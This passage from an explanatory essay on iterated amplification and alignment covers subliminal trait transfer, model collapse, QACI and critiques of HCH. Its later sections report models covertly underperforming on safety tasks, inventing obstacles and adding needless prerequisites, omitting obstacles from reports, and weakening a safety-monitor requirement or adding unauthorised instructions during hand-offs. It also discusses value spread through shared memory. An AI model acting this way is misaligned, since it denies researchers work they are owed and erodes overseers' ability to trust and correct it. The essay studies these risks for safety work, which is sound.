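In their experiments with numbers, the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Researchers also disagree about how far it depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In that paper's experiments, the effect vanished when all the weights were trained. However, OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to the results with GPT-4.1.

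In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same seven-billion-parameter model, trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the model's usual system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message), the tenth generation never mentioned owls. Its internal activations were still shifted towards the teachers' on all 20 test questions. Adding that shift to the activations of an untouched model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A behavioural test under one set of conditions can therefore miss a trait that is still there. Vo and colleagues studied only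 one harmless trait, and they chose two of their three teachers partly because most of their outputs passed the filter.

Testing only for the teacher's own trait is not enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait instead.

### Drift and collapse over many generations

Traits usually fade or stay about the same when models learn by imitation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained a new copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and the text in those runs generally became less coherent. In a separate experiment with chat answers, one model's superstitious optimism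 grew until the model wrote mostly lucky emojis.

Preference training was more dangerous. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original's, starting each generation from the latest weights. This setup imitates users who always like the newest version a little better. The models' traits grew stronger over a wide range of settings, while their text stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences kept getting shorter. Restarting from the original model in each generation removed the effect in nearly every setting.

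Quality can decline even if no particular trait grows. *Model collapse* is the loss of performance when each generation trains on more and more output from earlier ones. The standard example is a bell curve. Someone draws n samples from it, fits a new bell curve to them, draws n samples from that, and so on. If the fit uses the average squared distance from the sample mean, the expected variance after t generations is

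σ²(t) = σ²(0) × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. Rare cases disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them. A language model trained on its own typical answers may similarly lose unusual but correct approaches.

Unlike this example, iterated amplification improves the answers before the next model learns from them. But an improved answer can still be more typical, and Jayalath and colleagues saw their drafts converge while scores rose.

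Human data slows or prevents collapse, although researchers have not agreed on how reliably. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends adding new data to the old instead of replacing it, and keeping the share of real data high enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that small fixed shares of real data appear not to be enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse occurred even when real and synthetic data were mixed. Changing the training objective may delay collapse. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), models whose training objective ignored the tokens they were already most confident about could train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

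### Choosing questions, human data and tests

The training questions have to include the subquestions as well as the questions users care about. If X had trained only on 32-step questions, it would never have learned the two-step answers that everything else depends on. Christiano and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that every subquestion came up reasonably often. They made the tasks larger once X predicted at least 85% of the team's answers, but kept smaller tasks in the mix. For real tasks, developers can collect the subquestions workers ask and add them to the training questions.

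They should then compare the model's own answers with the amplified system's on a sample of questions from that pool. Training is worthwhile on questions where the amplified answers are better. Where they are no better, or where all the drafts already agree, training mainly reinforces the answers the model already gives.

Developers should keep all the original human data and add to it in each generation. The best share of human data varies between models, so it makes sense to train small versions with, say, 10%, 30% and 50% and compare them after several generations. Fresh human examples of how to split questions are especially valuable because people have to respond to the current model's mistakes rather than an earlier model's. Model-written answers are easier to replace. Anthony and colleagues saved time by reusing the moves of earlier, weaker experts, but developers who have the resources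 can have the newest amplified system answer the old questions again.

To notice decline, developers need a fixed set of questions that people have marked and that no generation trains on. They should compare each new model with the first generation as well as with its predecessor. A fall from 80% to 78% is hard to distinguish from chance with 500 questions, and detecting it with reasonable confidence takes over 3,000 if each model gets its own random sample. Giving both models the same questions makes the test more sensitive. Ten two-point falls in a row would add up to 20 points, which developers could detect with only 500 questions by comparing the latest model with the first generation.

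Accuracy can stay high while variety falls, so developers should also sample 32 answers to each of some of the questions and count the different approaches. Tests for unwanted traits should cover related traits and several system prompts, including none. A generation that fails should not produce data for the next one. Developers can go back to the last good data set, correct or remove what they added since, and train again from the original model.

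## Using refinement for alignment, and whether it can be trusted

Alignment researchers hope to use refinement in three ways. The first is to define an AI system's goal as whatever a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. The definition has to be right, but nobody has to carry out the thinking. The second is to have a slow team of people and older models grade a stronger model's work during training. The team has to do this many thousands of times, and training rewards the stronger model for every mistake in its favour. The third is to have models do alignment research, with each round building on the last. People can at least review the results before anyone acts on them.

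### QACI: a chain that defines a goal

Tamsin Leake's proposal QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", uses a chain of rounds as a definition. A researcher receives a large file of random data and has a limited time, say a week, to write another file in reply. The definition is based on what the researcher would have written if the first file had contained a question instead. Nobody asks the researcher that question, so an AI system has to estimate the reply.

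A week is too short to work out what a powerful AI should aim for, so the researcher may use the reply to request another interval. They could write, "Ask me again, with these notes in place of the question." Leake expects people mostly to run intervals in sequence like this, although they could also set up a tree or any other computation. They can use as many intervals as they like, because the intervals are hypothetical and no rival developer can overtake them while they think.

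The last reply is a function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for the action with the highest expected score. Leake prefers this to having the AI act on its best guess of the researcher's conclusion. Suppose the AI has three guesses, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Plan A scores 1 on the first guess and 0 on the others, while plan B scores 0.8 on all three. An AI that followed its best guess would choose A, even though A's expected score is 0.4 and B's is 0.8, while one that averaged over all three guesses would choose B.

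If 5% of the probability lies on guesses shaped by a hostile agent, averaging gives that agent a small influence on every decision. One commenter suggested drawing a single guess at random instead, which leaves a 95% chance of no hostile influence. Leake and Persson, who wrote QACI out as mathematics at the research organisation Orthogonal, considered replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes threats between scoring functions harder.

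### Finding the question in a model of the world

A mathematical goal can't simply refer to "the file on the researcher's laptop". It has to pick out that file among everything that exists. The definition therefore starts from all the universes that a computer program could describe, with more weight on the simpler ones, and searches each for the file. Let ω be the state of a universe at some moment and b the contents of the file. The search looks for two programs, f and g. The first separates the file from the rest of the world, τ:

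f(ω) = (b, τ)

The second puts a different file b′ into the same surroundings, which gives an altered world ω′. Applying f to that world must return the new file:

g(b′, τ) = ω′ and f(ω′) = (b′, τ)

Many pairs of programs would satisfy these conditions, so Leake and Persson give each pair a weight, roughly

simplicity of f and g × similarity of the pasts of ω and ω′ / running time of f and g

The first factor gives almost no weight to a program that contains a copy of the file, because the program is at least as long as the file. Without this factor, such a program could "find" the file in a rock. The second factor gives more weight to changes that keep the past the same, because the researcher in a world with a different past might be a different person.

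The definition locates the reply in the same way, in the future of the altered world. A reply counts only if it carries a signature computed from both the reply and the question, so an unrelated file is unlikely to pass for an answer.

The search might still settle on programs that scramble the file, so that inserting a question produces nonsense. Worse, an AI could make its goal easier by filling its surroundings with fake questions and replies that are simpler to find than the real ones. Leake and Persson try to exclude the fakes by requiring the question to lie between two large records of the world, one made before it and one made after it but before the AI starts. Leake also worried that distant civilisations might plant fakes, and it is unclear whether the ordering stops them.

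No computer can carry out this search, so any real AI would work from guesses about it. Even a perfect search would only return what the researcher would have concluded, and the attractors that worried Charlie Steiner in HCH could arise here too. QACI also makes the whole future depend on one chain whose intermediate notes people might never see.

### A judge for stronger models

In the second use, the chain produces a verdict on a new model's answer. A team of people and trusted models examines the answer over several rounds, and developers use the team's judgement as the reward. This works only if the team can detect what is wrong with the answer.

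Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, illustrated the difficulty with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A judge can easily run the program and see whether it solves the cube, but the program might also use the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Checking that a program does the job is much easier than checking that it does the job and nothing else. In his replies to the post, Christiano agreed that this was a real problem. He planned to use amplification to make the overseer smarter than the model it judges, and to give the overseer insight into that model's thinking, for example by sharing weights between the model and a second model that explains its actions. He called this *informed oversight* and considered it a hard, unsolved problem.

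People are also biased judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. The participants could discuss the questions with a model that they knew was usually but not always right. They got about 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have done better by accepting the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

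Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall (73% right against 69%). In a second experiment, people checked a model's long answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study with more encouraging results, and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

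The models were old, the judges were amateurs, and the sessions were short. But the bias could be stronger with a refined answer, because a judge who knows it went through twenty rounds has more reason to expect it to be right. Developers could have the judge read the best case for each conclusion before learning which one the chain reached.

### The argument from imitation

The case for the third use includes an argument that Steiner was answering when he described the bottlenecks in HCH. It has four premises:

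1. Some group of researchers could solve alignment if they had enough time.
2. A model can imitate those researchers accurately.
3. Many short rounds can replace one long effort, because the hand-offs lose little.
4. No hostile AI influences what the model imitates.

If all four premises hold, the imitation would also find a solution. If the last three hold and the imitation reaches a bad answer, the researchers would have reached one too. So an objection that applies equally to people thinking for a long time is no reason to prefer ordinary research.

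Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the imitation does as well as the people it copies. Those people may fail, and one commenter pointed out that some groups might solve the problem while others could not, so a developer would have to choose the right group in advance. Steiner added that developers might build dangerous AI before they could build fast, faithful imitations. Real researchers also run experiments, so an imitation that can only think and write lacks one of the main ways people discover their mistakes.

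### Is the imitation accurate?

Yudkowsky thinks it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a program that could beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. An AI that could imitate researchers exactly might therefore already be too powerful to use safely.

A less exact imitation may be enough, depending on what it gets wrong. Yudkowsky would still largely trust a model known to behave exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. However, knowing only that nobody can tell the model from a person would give developers no protection against flaws that people can't detect. The argument's proponent suggested that the model should ask the real person whenever its plausible hypotheses about the person's reply disagree. It would ask less often as it learned, but so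 far the method exists only in a theoretical model that is too demanding to run.

Current models learn to imitate a wide range of human writing and then receive further training, and the result can differ from a safety researcher in important ways. In November 2026 OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", a report on its model GPT-6 Astra. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff had noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026) that one researcher's project on sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly with a different model.

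OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
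|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that the doubt caused it. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and that one of the graders in that training tended to favour covertly reduced help over either an open refusal or full help. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. It found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that its reasoning did not reveal.

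An overcautious model is less alarming than a scheming one, but it still undermines the second premise. A researcher with doubts about an experiment could say so, and colleagues could then argue or find someone else to run it. But in a chain, if a model falsely reports that a method failed, the next worker has no reason to try it again. Over many rounds, invented obstacles like this could steer the work away from methods that would make models safer.

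### Do goals survive the hand-offs?

The third premise depends on how long workers take to catch up and on whether they pass on what they are trying to do. More time to read won't help them if the instructions they receive have changed.

OpenAI's agents have changed instructions in this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that a firm requirement to keep a safety monitor became looser when one agent passed the job to another. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that a model summarising its progress on a coding task added an instruction nobody had given, which said it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. It then continued the task and, as far as OpenAI could tell, behaved no differently. Other models added instructions to their summaries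 to conceal mistakes.

OpenAI chose to report these incidents, so they don't show how often goals change. A builder can measure that by giving the first worker ten unusual but harmless requirements and counting how many remain after each round. Small losses add up, as in repeated summaries. If each requirement has a 99% chance of being kept at each hand-off, all ten remain after twenty hand-offs only about 13% of the time. If a program attaches the original instructions to every round, no worker has to restate them, though a worker can still misinterpret them.

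Shared memory poses a wider risk, because notes from one task can affect many others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in small ways, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant, but occasionally it writes a note that makes later copies more inclined to try to improve how AI systems are treated. Values that motivate a model to influence its successors are especially likely to spread this way. If each note led to 1.2 new ones on average, there would be about six times as many after ten generations, whereas at 0.8 the number would fall to about a tenth.

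Tests before release could miss the problem, since the model would still behave well at that stage. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. It suggests keeping memory in readable text, splitting it into separate stores, resetting it from time to time, and using a monitor that has no access to the memory. Developers could also plant a harmless note and count its copies to estimate the copying rate in their own system.

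### Can a hostile AI influence the imitation?

If a model accurately predicts what researchers would write in a world with a hostile AI, its predictions will include whatever that AI has persuaded them to believe. The argument's proponent therefore wanted to imitate a limited community instead of the whole world, and later added that this influence was a bigger problem than it had first seemed.

The model doing the imitation could also be hostile itself. Yudkowsky examined a scheme that Christiano had once described, in which developers train a million different predictors, compare them with real people and discard those that predict badly. Suppose the imitated people exchange 10¹⁵ messages and a hostile predictor needs a chance to corrupt 10⁹ of them. It has to take a millionth of its probability away from honest messages. Each comparison with a real person therefore lowers its standing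 by about one part in a million, and after n comparisons its odds against an honest predictor have fallen by a factor of

e^(−n / 1,000,000)

Reducing the odds to one in a thousand takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day. With a million predictors, some will be lucky, so Yudkowsky put the number of comparisons at fourteen million. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a handful per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway, and now had more hope for verifying models and understanding their internals.

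### Armstrong: what does each step preserve?

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, objected to the idea that iterated amplification "preserves alignment" from one model to the next. A system is usually aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is harmless as long as it can't affect which messages people send or receive. Let T(n) be the tasks given to the nth model and P(n) the options open to it. A step that preserves alignment guarantees, at most:

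If model n is aligned on T(n) with P(n), then model n + 1 is aligned on T(n) with P(n).

But developers want to give the new model harder tasks and more options, so they need it to be aligned on T(n + 1) with P(n + 1), which the first statement doesn't imply.

Splitting up a task can also leave workers without the context they need to weigh trade-offs. A worker whose job is to drive someone to a meeting may have to decide whether it is acceptable to run over a pigeon, which depends on whether the bird is common or the last of its kind. Giving the worker the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the task, and nobody can write a complete list of trade-offs to use instead.

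Armstrong also compared the person at the top to a king who depends on his ministers' summaries. The ministers can lead him to almost any decision without lying, and a shared bias is enough to do this. If the person asks several copies of a model for a plan and accepts the first plan they like, training on these choices selects for copies that win approval quickly. After a few generations, the models may be very good at manipulating the person.

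The main reply is that Christiano doesn't expect each model to have a complete set of human values. He wants it to be *corrigible*, meaning that it tries to help its user and keep the user in control. This aim can stay the same as tasks change, and small errors in learning it may do less damage than small errors in learning values. A commenter who offered this defence warned that the advantage might disappear on closer study. Corrigibility also leaves the king's problem partly unsolved, because ministers who sincerely want to help can still share a bias.

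Armstrong was more favourable to a limited version, in which people moderately amplify their abilities and then use them to solve the remaining alignment problems. This fits the third use. A research team needs to be reliable for only a few generations, while the full scheme must stay reliable however capable the models become.

### Yudkowsky: can workers steer what they don't understand?

A system may not be well-meaning even if all its parts are. Yudkowsky imagines good people who each carry out small steps of a program without knowing what it does. Their goodness has no effect on the result, because none of them can tell whether it is harmful. He also asks how workers who live for only one day, and who start with arithmetic and can learn algebra in that time, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by blindly following steps, the system would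 understand something that no worker did, and no worker could steer the system.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but replied that misalignment comes from particular *optimization pressures*, meaning processes that select for results nobody wants. He planned to start with weak models free of such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

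A chain avoids part of the problem, since each worker sees the whole answer, but a worker can read an answer without understanding it. The operating system that more than 1,000 subagents built in 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, because each subagent already knew a lot about programming and people could test it by starting it up.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a network plays Go a little better the longer it runs, up to a limit. If nobody tells it who won, running it longer can't take it past that limit. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. Yudkowsky would trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos to do good things, but doubted that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

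### Wentworth: do copies of people form a bad bureaucracy?

John Wentworth calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expects it to fail as large organisations do. In his view, most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, but large organisations still go wrong because it is hard to coordinate people and divide work cleanly between them. He presents this as a deliberately one-sided intuition. He also cites Ought's relay experiment, which was too loosely controlled to be strong evidence.

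The researcher Wei Dai replied that copies of one person, unlike employees, share the same interests and are cheap enough for the system to use far more coordinators. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in companies of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where the residents trusted each other but spent hours a week negotiating rules, because they had no quick way to tell each other what a risk would cost. They eventually agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the others a set price for it.

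Wentworth also worries that persuasive messages could reach the top of a large tree whether or not they are true, even if every worker is honest. A worker may ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it up. A commenter on Christiano's post described a tree of 1.1 billion workers. If one in a million of them did this, there would be about 1,100 such messages, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top.

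Wentworth accepts that model workers have an advantage over employees, because developers can work out a careful way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each person. He wants such methods tested before anyone relies on them. He is also more hopeful about copies that work in small teams, with open forums and rewards for solving problems, than about copies in a strict hierarchy. A short chain with access to experiments is closer to one of these small teams than to the infinite tree, so his objection applies most strongly to designs that split a question many times.

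### What to ask to see

Suppose the answer after 40 rounds of refinement is that a promising method for detecting deception in models doesn't work. A safety team then has to decide whether to abandon the method.

The team should first ask for the original instructions and the instructions each worker received. A program can list the differences, and a person should read every change to a requirement. The team also needs the code and logs behind each reported obstacle, and should reproduce the obstacle that mattered most. A final summary is not enough because it may be incomplete. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that these newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

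Next, someone should rerun the decisive experiment twice, once with neutral names and comments so that it doesn't look like safety research, and once with a model from another developer. If the method works in either run, the original conclusion is doubtful. If the workers shared a memory, someone should also rerun the last few rounds without it.

Before reading the chain's verdict, the judges should see the best argument that the method works and the best argument that it doesn't. They also need a record of their own accuracy on similar reports, including some with planted errors. If 90% of reports are right, a judge who accepts everything will be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. The record should therefore show both the share of wrong reports the judges rejected and the share of right reports they rejected by mistake.
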